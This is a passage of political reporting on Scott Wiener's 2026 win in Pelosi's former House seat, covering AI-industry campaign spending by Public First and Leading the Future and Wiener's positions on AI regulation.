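Wiener won Pelosi's House seat in November 2026, beating Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor and fellow Democrat, who conceded the day after the election. He led 55 percent to 44 with about 57 percent of the vote counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*.

Pelosi had endorsed Chan in May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). This makes it a little more believable that she wanted to hold Wiener back when she opposed SB 1047 in 2024. It is far from proof, since she could have preferred Chan for reasons that arose later.

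Public First, the biggest known outside spender on AI in the race, transferred $3 million to a committee backing Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarized TechCrunch's reporting. The total may have been higher, because Zhou (2026) called the sum "another" $3 million in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*. The liberal pro-Israel group J Street also announced a $60,000 advertising campaign for Wiener in the primary.

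Opponents criticized the Public First money because so much of it came from Anthropic. Wiener answered that the group supported him because he had been the first lawmaker in the country to introduce and pass AI regulation, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). Both the criticism and his answer could be right, since Anthropic had backed SB 53 and had an interest in electing a legislator who listened to it. Wiener now wants a strong federal regulator, mandatory audits and a kill switch, and he opposes broad preemption of state laws.

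News accounts report no spending by Leading the Future against Wiener, although he had written two of the country's best-known AI safety bills and the group had spent $8 million to defeat Bores. The group may have learned from the backlash in New York. It also had little to gain from opposing Wiener, because the alternative was a progressive with union support who was unlikely to be friendlier to the industry.
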